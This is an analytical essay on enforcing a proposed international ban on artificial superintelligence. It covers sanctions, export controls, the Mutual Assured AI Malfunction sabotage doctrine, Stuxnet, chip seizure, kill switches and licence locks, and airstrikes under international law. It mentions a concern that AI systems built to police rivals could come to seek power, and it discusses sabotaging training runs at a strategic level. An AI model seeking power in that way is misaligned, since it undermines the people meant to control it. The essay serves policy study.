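Visa bans are easy to impose but probably do little to an AI programme. They might help it, since researchers who can't work abroad have fewer alternatives to the state laboratory. The drafts offer asylum to informants, and a ban on all of a country's scientists would conflict with that offer. Barring officials but admitting researchers would make more sense. MIRI proposes to deter experts in participating states from moving to a defecting state by threatening arrest and by paying for them to do safer research at home.

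Asset freezes take effect within days, but a government can still pay its scientists and builders in its own currency and needs foreign money mainly for hardware. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, an amount many middle-sized states could afford. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves, and the war continued. A freeze would do more to stop a private company than a state, especially if the company has foreign investors.

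Wider trade restrictions can sometimes also deny a defecting state the means to build superintelligence. A large data centre needs transformers, cooling plant and perhaps gas turbines, and few firms make the largest turbines. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-parties. That would reduce a company's profits but hardly affect a military project with no customers.

A full embargo both pressures a government to change course and restricts what it can import, and it can fail at the first while succeeding at the second. The UN imposed one on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave, and an American-led coalition drove his army out the following year. But George Lopez and David Cortright argued in 2004 that the sanctions had kept Iraq from importing what it needed to rebuild its weapons programmes. The embargo also impoverished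 ordinary Iraqis for more than a decade, which wore down international support for it.

An embargo can also make a government hurry. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, Japan had perhaps two years of supplies, and its leaders chose to go to war before the oil ran out. A state under a chip embargo might likewise make a final attempt at ASI while its ageing chips are still useful.

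### How often sanctions change policy

The best-known attempt to measure the success of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the target met the demand and how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases, or about 35%, counted as successes.

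The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five, which lowers the success rate to about 4%. He attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force and found no evidence in eight that the target had given in. He classed six as trade disputes rather than sanctions over political goals, and considered three too unclear to judge.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Elliott replied that governments normally combine sanctions with other pressure, so it is unreasonable to credit sanctions only when they work alone. That is a fair way to judge foreign policy in general, but Pape's stricter test seems more relevant to an ASI ban, because the parties would use sanctions partly to avoid using force. Sanctions that work only once a military attack is under way would not serve that purpose.

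The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covers 204 sanctions episodes and reports success in 34% of them. The rate was 51% when the sanctioning states wanted a modest change and about 30% when they wanted to weaken a country's military or obtain some other major change. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would see giving up its programme as a major change.

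These figures may understate deterrence. Daniel Drezner has argued that a threat of sanctions often works best when nobody has to carry it out, and such cases are easy to overlook. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that states that depend heavily on the United States tend not to start a nuclear weapons programme, because they expect American sanctions. Those that do start, he argued, have usually decided that they can withstand sanctions, so sanctions have a poor record against them. South Korea fits the first part of his argument. In 1976, after American pressure, it cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. An ASI ban might likewise restrain many states without any visible success.

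### Iran and North Korea

MIRI cites Iran and North Korea as good precedents for dealing with states that pursue dangerous technology. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, when the country had a few hundred centrifuges. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The pressure became severe only in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half.

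Iran accepted interim limits in November 2013, almost seven years after the first UN sanctions, and a full agreement in 2015. It cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and got most of the sanctions lifted. It also kept the right to enrich uranium, although the UN had originally told it to stop. Sanctions probably helped produce this compromise. An ASI ban leaves less room for compromise, although a state could give up forbidden training and keep its permitted AI services.

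The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran's economy suffered badly, but in 2019 Iran began to exceed the agreed limits. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Severe sanctions had led Iran to accept limits when it could expect relief in return, but they did not keep it within those limits after the United States withdrew that relief.

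UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through a procedure called snapback. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, any participant could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Since a veto could only block continued relief, no permanent member could use one to stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August, and Russia and China tried to delay it but failed.

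The procedure worked legally, but it didn't produce agreement or compliance. Russia and China declared the sanctions void, and China remained the main buyer of Iranian oil. In November 2025 Iran ended an arrangement for restoring inspections. By late December its currency had fallen to record lows and protests over the economy had begun. At the end of the year Iran had neither given up enrichment nor let inspectors verify its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from that of the June air strikes.

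Sanctions failed more clearly against North Korea, which tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. The Security Council tightened sanctions after each test, and by the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, and capped its fuel imports. North Korea's recorded exports to China fell by almost 90% in 2018. In February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United States lifted the most damaging sanctions, but President Trump refused. In 2025 SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

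Outside help also weakened the sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At 2025 prices, that would pay for about 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A lack of money would not have stopped North Korea from buying a large cluster, so the enforcer would have to rely on denying it the chips.

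### Sanctions against a deadline

Sanctions on Iran took almost seven years to produce even a partial agreement. In the earlier example, a state needed 18 months to build a secret site and 134 days to train a model there. If other governments learned of the site as training began, ordinary sanctions would have only those 134 days to work. One training run may not produce ASI, so sanctions might still affect the next attempt, but governments could not safely assume that the first run would fail.

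Supporters of a ban reply that states should be denied chips before they have enough hardware to defect. This is the main economic defence in the 2025 drafts, and it avoids the timing problem as long as the state really lacks the chips. It does little against a party that already has a million monitored chips and expels the inspectors.

Automatic penalties could also save time. The middle-powers proposal attaches a set penalty to each forbidden step, and all members would apply it together. The United States and China could adapt the snapback rule for the November draft, so that penalties would follow a breach unless both countries voted to stop them. A great power could then no longer veto penalties against itself or an ally. But a false alarm could trigger penalties against an innocent state. The safest triggers would be facts that are easy to confirm, such as undeclared chips that inspectors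 have counted or a state's refusal to let inspectors in.

A bigger problem is that the expected gain from superintelligence may outweigh almost any sanction. Suppose sanctions cost a country 10% of its annual income for three years, and its leader values superintelligence at ten years of that income. Defection then looks worthwhile if the chance of success is above 3%. Doubling the sanctions raises that threshold to only 6%. Denying the country chips lowers its chance of success instead. If that chance falls from 50% to 2%, defection no longer looks worthwhile, even under the original sanctions.

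Supporters of the middle-powers plan accept that even complete isolation may not deter a superpower once it believes superintelligence is within reach. They therefore want the agreement in place early, and their plan allows for self-defence in extreme cases. MIRI warns that if other states doubt they can stop a defector, they may abandon the ban and join the race.

### Trading partners and retaliation

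Sanctions can be profitable to ignore. China has bought Iranian oil at a discount, and brokers in Southeast Asia have earned money from restricted chips. Governments usually respond with secondary sanctions, which punish foreign firms for dealing with the target. These work best when the firm needs the enforcer's market more than the target's. MIRI would also offer technical assistance and help with monitoring costs to poorer countries that join the ban.

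The chip market is easier to police than the oil market because it has so few suppliers. Dozens of countries sell oil, but only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. Third countries can resell only what the original makers have shipped, so if the makers and their host countries cooperate, smugglers compete for a limited supply. General sanctions lack this advantage because food, fuel and money can come from almost anywhere.

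The largest economies can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within a month it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Commercial interests and the threat of retaliation can evidently lead governments to loosen controls that officials describe as vital to national security.

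Middle powers would face even more pressure if they tried to sanction the United States. Their proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Acting together would make it harder for the United States to punish one of them alone. As a rough illustration, $200 billion of damage would be 10% of annual output for a country with a $2 trillion economy, but less than 1% for a coalition with a fifth of world output. The coalition would share the loss this way only if the other members compensated the country that was hit.

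The United States could instead offer one coalition member a trade deal or threaten to withdraw its military protection. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and thinks each member would have much to gain by leaving. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage, but says that using it would be economically suicidal. Supporters have suggested heavy penalties for members that leave. These might hold the coalition together once it existed, but they would give cautious governments another reason not to join.

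### Which defectors economic pressure could stop

Economic pressure is most likely to work against a company that breaks the ban without its government's support. The government can freeze the company's accounts, stop its deliveries and seize its hardware, while other countries cut it off from its customers. If the government ignores the violation, sanctions on the country would give it a reason to act, and it could comply without giving up a project of its own.

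A small or middle-sized state that stays outside the ban and has few chips could also be contained, but only if the main chip suppliers and transit countries joined and cloud companies monitored or refused its business. The state might still smuggle in enough hardware to exceed the training limit. But it would struggle to assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that the largest recent models have needed, unless better algorithms made that many unnecessary.

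How well export controls and sanctions work against a state that cheats in secret depends largely on when other states find out. If they discover the project while the state is still buying equipment, they can stop the remaining deliveries and threaten trade that the state depends on. They would also need to offer believable sanctions relief in return for shutting the project down, which Iran lacked after 2018. Sanctions would be too slow if the chips are already running, or if a state leaves the ban with a large stock of monitored chips.

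A state as isolated as North Korea has little trade left to lose, so denying it chips is the only economic measure likely to matter. China and Russia would have to enforce the denial, since either could defeat it by supplying hardware. The parties could agree on this more easily in advance than after a crisis had given China or Russia a reason to want the isolated state's help.

Export controls and sanctions are hardest to use against the United States and China. China has its own chip industry and can retaliate through trade, and American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Economic measures could restrain either country mainly before it defected, through production caps, joint control of chipmaking equipment and limits on the chips it may hold.

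## Sabotage, seizure and remote shutdown

Sanctions come too late against a state that is already training on its chips. The other parties could still disrupt the training from a distance, stop the next delivery of hardware or seize the chips, without bombing a data centre. While everyone is still obeying the ban, the parties could also set up a way to switch off one another's chips later.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

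The best-known plan for sabotaging AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that great powers will deter one another from a bid for AI dominance without a ban or any other signed agreement. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

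A state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else could dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, but if it loses control, they may die along with it. Its rivals have reason to wreck the project in either case, and a state that expects them to succeed has little reason to start.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the attacks to escalate. Spies would first find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers would then secretly sabotage the work, for instance by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that failed, the attacker could turn to open cyberattacks on cooling or power supplies, then to physical attacks on data centres, and in the worst case to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

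The plan assumes that rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and that its owner cannot protect it. A state could bury a very large data centre to protect it, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and replacing the chips later would be almost as hard as rebuilding the site. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it, and rivals would have years to interfere with the construction.

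MAIM would let states keep developing AI at a similar pace. To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on which projects are destabilising and which are ordinary uses of AI. Governments would also explain their escalation ladders to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. In a more formal version, rivals would share off-switches for the most dangerous projects.

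### Doubts about deterrence by sabotage

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* disputes the assumption that rivals can see one another's progress. Satellites and power records rarely show what a data centre is computing, which supports that doubt.

Rivals also have to know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption that AI progress will reach a point outsiders can detect while they can still stop it. Rivals who wait for clear signs of superintelligence may be too late, but if they act on early signs, they will attack projects whose owners never meant to seek dominance. A ban avoids part of this problem by setting a training limit far below what anyone considers dangerous, although setting a limit doesn't prove that it is in the right place.

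In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reject the claim that states lack the foresight to act. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports them, since Israel and the United States acted against Iran's programme years before it could have produced a bomb. Great powers have been more cautious with each other. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, and American officials considered stopping China's before its first test in 1964 but decided against it.

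Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of the whole scheme. One reason for doubt is that sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can deter an attack it couldn't prevent, as long as enough of its missiles would survive to retaliate, but a saboteur has to stop the project before it succeeds. Even if the sabotage works, the target loses money and time but can try again.

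In the earlier model of deterrence, the more a leader expects to gain relative to what they would lose if stopped, the more reliable a threat has to be. If they would lose only the project itself, and superintelligence would be worth a hundred times as much, the chance of being stopped has to be about 99% to deter them. Few cyber operations are that reliable. Most of the deterrence in MAIM would therefore have to come from the threat of something worse than sabotage.

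Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and reviews the case for and against each. Doubts about whether a rival would stop a project also compound. For example, if the rival has a 70% chance of noticing the project in time, a 70% chance of then deciding to attack, and a 70% chance of the attack succeeding, it will stop the project only about a third of the time.

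*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that in any such system somebody "doesn't get the word". It also predicts that the arrangement will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects harder to deter. But the paper finds that racing to build advanced AI also risks escalation, so these objections don't show that racing would be safer.

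### How a ban changes the threat

The 2025 drafts use the same threat as MAIM, but to stop everyone from building superintelligence rather than to stop any one state from pulling ahead.

| | MAIM | The 2025 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies an attack | A bid for dominance, with no fixed threshold | Work towards ASI that breaks the limits on training, chips or research |
| Who may act | Any state that is able to | Any party |
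| Evidence | The attacker's own intelligence | "Credible evidence", which the attacker judges first |
| Milder steps first | The attacker decides | Required, except in emergencies |
| How the target learns what would end the attack | From the attacker's warnings, if it gives any | From a public statement |
| Review afterwards | None | By the Executive Council |
| What the attacker gives up | Its own bid for dominance | All forbidden AI development |

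Under both drafts, a party that takes a Protective Action must publicly name the activities and equipment it is targeting, state what would end the action and promise to stop when that happens. In the text on If Anyone Builds It, the action ends if the agency certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, the target surrenders or destroys its chips under verification, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. A government under attack would therefore know how to make the attack stop, which MAIM doesn't guarantee.

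That duty is hard to reconcile with covert sabotage. The drafts let the attacker delay its statement until "security permits", and a government could stretch that delay for years. But a target that doesn't know it is under attack can't comply with demands, and other states learn nothing from an attack they never hear about. A party could avoid some of these problems by first warning the target privately to admit inspectors by a certain date. The warning would give the target time to strengthen its defences, so it is least risky when the attacker has several ways of stopping the project.

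*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime based on the threat of sabotage, and suggests supporting it with agreements. States could define which AI capabilities worry them and start tracking chips early, because without some openness they couldn't trust one another not to run secret projects. With enough such agreements, MAIM would resemble the inspection system of a ban, though states would have no duty to stop development.

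### Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues compare secret attacks on AI training to Stuxnet, which *If Anyone Builds It* cites as a precedent for Protective Actions. Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although neither has officially admitted this. The worm interfered with the equipment that controlled the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and ran some of them at damaging speeds. It also showed the operators normal readings, so they had trouble finding out why machines kept failing.

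IAEA reports indicate that Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear proliferation, suggested that Stuxnet had destroyed them. The number destroyed by Stuxnet is only an estimate, because Iran's centrifuges also often broke for other reasons.

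How much Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme is more disputed. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some outside experts doubted this because enrichment had recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the worm had little lasting effect and might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant. Sanctions, scarce materials and poor centrifuge design were also slowing the programme, so nobody can say exactly how much of the delay Stuxnet caused.

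Even on the generous estimate, Stuxnet did not end the programme, and by 2013 Iran had about twice as many centrifuges. But severe sanctions began only in 2012, and Iran accepted interim limits the following year. If the worm did delay Iran by 18 months, it may have given the sanctions time to work.

Stuxnet also spread beyond its target. By September 2010 it had infected around 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, and security researchers were publishing analyses of how it worked. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and for one in 2012 that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iran may have had motives other than retaliation for Stuxnet, but an enforcer should expect retaliation in kind.

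A loss on the scale of Natanz would matter less to an AI project. If a state lost a ninth of its chips during the 134-day training run in the earlier example, the run would take about 17 days longer.

### Delay, hardened sites and mistaken blame

Crashing a training run gains very little time. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and are used to failures. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, and still finished the model. To gain months, a saboteur would have to disable equipment that takes months to replace, or spoil the work without anybody noticing.

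Sabotage only delays a project, but delay is worth more under a ban than under MAIM. In a race, a delayed state's rivals keep advancing, and any of them might build the dangerous system first. Under a ban, the other states have stopped, so they can use the time for inspections, sanctions and negotiation. The delay is useful only if they act during it. If the project's researchers tripled the efficiency of their algorithms during a one-year delay, they would need only a third as many chips when they resumed, and the next sabotage attempt would have a smaller target.

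Secret tampering also carries a danger that had no equivalent at Natanz. Supporters of a ban fear ASI because developers can't reliably determine what a trained system will pursue. Corrupting the training might weaken the system, but it might also make it less predictable without its developers knowing. Stopping the computation seems safer than altering what the model learns. *Against racing to AGI* raises a related concern that under MAIM, states would want AI systems that strongly favour their owners and police their rivals, which could encourage the systems to seek power.

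The threat of attack could also drive projects underground. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, and Western governments revealed it in September 2009, before anyone had publicly identified Stuxnet. Fear of bombing probably explains the location better than fear of hackers. The main halls at Natanz were also underground, and Stuxnet still got in. Thick rock offers little protection against a disloyal employee or a compromised supplier, though a state that isolates its computers and screens its staff will be harder to sabotage.

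Burying a data centre is expensive mainly for the largest ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 15 MW and some 2,000 square metres, so a state might fit it into an existing mine or military bunker. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests an international ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines. The 2025 drafts don't include such a ban, but they require declared sites to be open to inspectors, and might also require that inspectors can reach them within 12 hours from an international airport. A rule against bunkers would let the other parties treat an underground cluster as a violation without finding out what it was computing.

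The victim of an unattributed attack may blame the wrong state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and officials suspected the Iraqi government. Investigators traced the attack to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Hackers who attacked computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues that pointed to North Korea, but the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

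A state with a secret AI project might have several enemies capable of sabotage, and it might also mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack. If it wrongly retaliated against a nuclear power, the consequences could be far worse than the loss of a training run. A party to the ban that sabotaged the project could reduce this risk by telling the target at once, in confidence, that it was responsible. It would lose deniability, but the other parties have already promised not to retaliate for a measured Protective Action. The attacker would have more reason to stay silent if the target were outside the ban and had made no such promise.

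### Intercepting shipments and seizing chips

Seizing hardware is easier to explain in public than hacking and leaves physical evidence, but it depends much more on where the hardware is. In December 2002, Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States let the cargo go because it found no legal ground to keep it. The following year, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which participating states cooperate to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction.

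In October 2003 Germany and Italy, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Secret talks had begun before the interception, so the seizure doesn't fully explain the decision, but it showed Libya that foreign governments knew what it was buying.

AI chips are harder to intercept because they are small and valuable enough to travel by air. A packed server with eight H100s weighs about 170 kilograms, so a large cargo aircraft with a 100-tonne capacity could carry about 4,700 chips by weight. Training on that many chips could reach the ban's limit in about six days. Customs officers can search the cargo at an airport in a cooperating country, but once the plane has left, stopping it would mean forcing it to land. Interception also doesn't affect chips a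 state makes itself, so it would be a weak measure against China.

Seizing a working cluster on the defecting state's territory would amount to a small invasion. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers, which weigh about 160 tonnes without their racks and cables. Soldiers could disable that much equipment in a raid, but they could hardly carry it away. Parties could realistically take chips that the defector keeps abroad or surrenders under pressure. In January 2004 the United States flew about 25 tonnes of nuclear equipment and documents out of Libya with the Libyan government's consent.

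Even a seizure on a state's own territory can provoke retaliation. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked Nexperia's exports from China, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order in November. A small party that confiscated a great power's AI chips could expect at least as strong a response, so it would need the other parties' support beforehand.

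Someone would also have to look after the confiscated chips. The treaty text on *If Anyone Builds It* counts even broken chips as working until the agency has certified their destruction, and it forbids parties to destroy chips without the agency's oversight. The same rules should cover seized chips, because otherwise an enforcing state could add a defector's chips to its own.

### Shutdown mechanisms agreed in advance

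The notes on withdrawal in *If Anyone Builds It* mention three ways to make hardware less useful to a state that leaves the treaty. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, several states could control the licences that keep chips running, or parties could place important data centres in third countries. The treaty text includes none of these, and its drafters say it sticks to minimal deterrence methods.

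A mutual kill switch would let either country permanently shut off the other's data centres. No such system is known to exist between rival states. Cutting the power to a building is simple, but the owner can restore it, so a permanent switch would have to disable the chips. It would also have to resist tampering by an owner with guards, engineers and plenty of time, who could probably remove it eventually. An alarm that detected tampering might therefore be more useful than the switch, because it would alert the other side that a breakout had begun.

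Both governments would have good reasons to refuse. The United States has far more AI chips than China, so it would have more to lose from a pair of switches. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to shut down its data centres, and might act first. A hacker who got control of the system could disable both countries' AI services. The switches would be easier to accept if the shutdown were temporary and the data centres did no military or other essential work.

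Each licensed chip would contain a lock that needs a new digital permission at regular intervals, and several states would have to approve each renewal. If a country left the ban, the others would withhold their approval, and its chips would stop automatically when their licences ran out. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that need licences. Joint approval has a precedent in the "dual-key" arrangement for the American Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1958 to 1963, which neither country could launch alone.

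The length of the licence determines how long a defecting state could keep using its chips. A million H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 15 days, so a state with that many chips that defected just after renewing a 30-day licence would have time for two such runs. Licences lasting a day or two would remove most of that time, but a short failure in the licensing system could then shut down hospitals and businesses that rely on AI.

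States would also have to decide how many approvals a chip needs to keep running. Suppose five states issue licences, and each has an independent 2% chance every month of refusing for reasons unrelated to AI. If all five must approve, a country has about a 70% chance of a wrongful shutdown within a year. If any three are enough, the risk almost disappears, but a defector that is one of the five could keep its chips running with the approval of two allies.

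On-chip locks are not ready for use against governments. In 2024 Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure but possibly workable versions might take only months. If Anyone Builds It relied on these estimates in 2025. The treaty's drafters had seen little progress since those estimates, but were optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if the chips were already being tracked. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could block such controls, like location reports, by declining to update the chip's built-in software. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that can show which country a chip is in, but disabling a chip against its owner's wishes is much harder.

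Political resistance has started well before the technology exists. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers. American allies have similar worries about American equipment. In March 2025 the Pentagon denied rumours that it could remotely disable F-35 fighter jets it had sold abroad. A lock under joint control would be fairer than one controlled by Washington, but the chip's designer would know its weaknesses better than anyone.

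Placing data centres in third countries needs the least new technology. Companies already rent computing power across borders, and American firms are building large AI data centres in the Gulf. If the owner's government broke the ban, the host could cut the power and confiscate the chips. Iran accepted something similar in December 2015, when it shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia under the nuclear deal. Iran could no longer reach that uranium, although it could still produce more.

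If a country's AI chips were hosted abroad to enforce a ban, the host would need the legal right to enter the site and switch everything off. Governments usually seek the opposite arrangement. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important state records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without permission. Few governments would run military or intelligence work at a site the host could shut down, so most would want to keep some chips at home. Hosting chips abroad also wouldn't deny the owner its models and algorithms, which it could copy before a dispute began.

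Choosing a host would also be difficult. The United States would not trust a country that depends on China, and China would not trust an American ally. A small neutral state might satisfy both at first, but if it had to confiscate a great power's chips, that power could threaten it with sanctions or send troops to take them back. Putting both powers' data centres in the same country could make that less likely, since each would then have an interest in protecting the host from the other.

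## Military strikes on data centres

If sabotage fails and nobody can seize the chips, the parties' last option is to destroy them by military force. Yudkowsky proposed this two years before the treaty drafts, and it remains the most disputed part of the case for a ban.

### From the TIME article to the drafts

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and track every AI chip sold. He added that if intelligence showed a country outside such an agreement was building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics accused him of calling for violence.

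Yudkowsky replied that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate should admit the downside. He distinguished lawful force, such as a police officer's, from what people usually mean by violence. He said he had meant conventional strikes and did not endorse using nuclear weapons first. He also conceded that most treaties bind only their members and that threatening a non-member would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. One critic objected that the strike had been unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. This objection is serious because Yudkowsky's defence depends on the force being lawful.

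The 2025 book kept the threat of military strikes but placed it among other measures. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the book calls for an international coalition to stop rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". The online supplement at If Anyone Builds It adds that saving humanity would justify even a war, if the target chose to escalate. Transformer's *Book Review* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for just talking about bombing data centres instead of pointing out that a threat of force implicitly backs every international agreement. Pointing this out might have made the proposal sound less strange, but a treaty would still have to specify who may attack, on what evidence and until when.

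### What Article XII permits

Article XII of both drafts, worded almost identically, allows a party to act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting forbidden work aimed at ASI, or "imminently intends" to. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the article covers violations of the rules on training, chip clusters, chip production, monitoring and research. Because both drafts presume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at ASI, a training run slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP could expose a data centre to attack. A building with no chips in it yet could also be attacked if the evidence of intent were good enough.

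Force must be a last resort, after sanctions and the other milder steps on the escalation ladder, except in emergencies. Since 10,000 H100s can reach the training limit in three days, an attacker could call almost any running cluster an emergency and skip those steps. A safer text would limit the exception to projects near or beyond the scale of today's largest models, and require a demand for inspection first in every other case.

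Any party can decide to attack without the Executive Council's permission. This avoids delay and the veto, but it lets the most frightened government judge how much evidence is enough.

The attack must also be necessary and proportionate. Proportionality usually restrains a government by making it weigh the harm it would do against the harm it would prevent, but this comparison restrains very little when the harm to be prevented is extinction. Suppose a strike would kill 50 people, and the project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected loss from leaving the project alone is 8,000 lives, 160 times the deaths from the strike, so the strike looks justified. Lawyers often measure proportionality in self-defence differently, by asking whether the force exceeds what is needed to stop the attack. That test would still restrain an enforcer, who couldn't justify destroying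 an occupied data centre if cutting a power line would stop the training.

Article XII forbids an attacker to use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing the regime or pursuing wider military aims. It rules out permanent occupation but doesn't mention temporary occupation, which troops might need in order to search a bunker or remove chips.

The attacker must publish its aims and its conditions for stopping. One condition is that inspectors verify the surrender or destruction of the chips, but neither draft provides for a pause in the bombing during the inspection. A government that wanted to comply might be unable to get inspectors safely to the site. A short automatic ceasefire once the target accepted inspection would fix this, though the target could use the time to move equipment.

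Parties promise not to retaliate for a measured action, and the Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds the force unjustified, it can impose the same penalties as for illegal AI work. Neither draft requires that a country be compensated if another party destroys one of its data centres that was not breaking the ban.

### Self-defence before an attack

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace. Article XII relies on Article 51, arguing that the scale and speed of the threat from ASI may require pre-emptive action.

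Some lawyers hold that a state may defend itself only once an attack has begun. Others say it may also act against an imminent attack, and they usually take their test from a dispute over the steamer Caroline. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the ship, which had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

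A forbidden training run would rarely pass that test. Nobody knows how much computation ASI requires, so an enforcer could prove that a state had crossed the treaty's limit without being able to show that disaster was near. The state also wouldn't be planning an attack. Its leaders would expect to control the system, and the danger would be that they were wrong. Article 51 deals with armed attacks, and a reckless training run is hard to describe as one.

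Supporters can argue that imminence should mean the last chance to act. If a finished superintelligence could not be stopped, that chance would come before the system existed, when Webster's "moment for deliberation" might still last for months. The United States made a similar argument in its 2002 security strategy, which proposed adapting the idea of imminence to weapons of mass destruction. Many governments rejected this, partly because almost any state can claim that its rival will be harder to stop next year. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack but said states should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

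A plea of necessity fits the problem better than a claim of self-defence. Under the International Law Commission's rules of 2001, a state may sometimes break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, even if the target intends no harm. But the same rules exclude the plea where it would excuse a breach of the most basic norms, and lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among those. A court might therefore find that a government acted illegally in bombing a data centre to save humanity, even if many people thought it was right.

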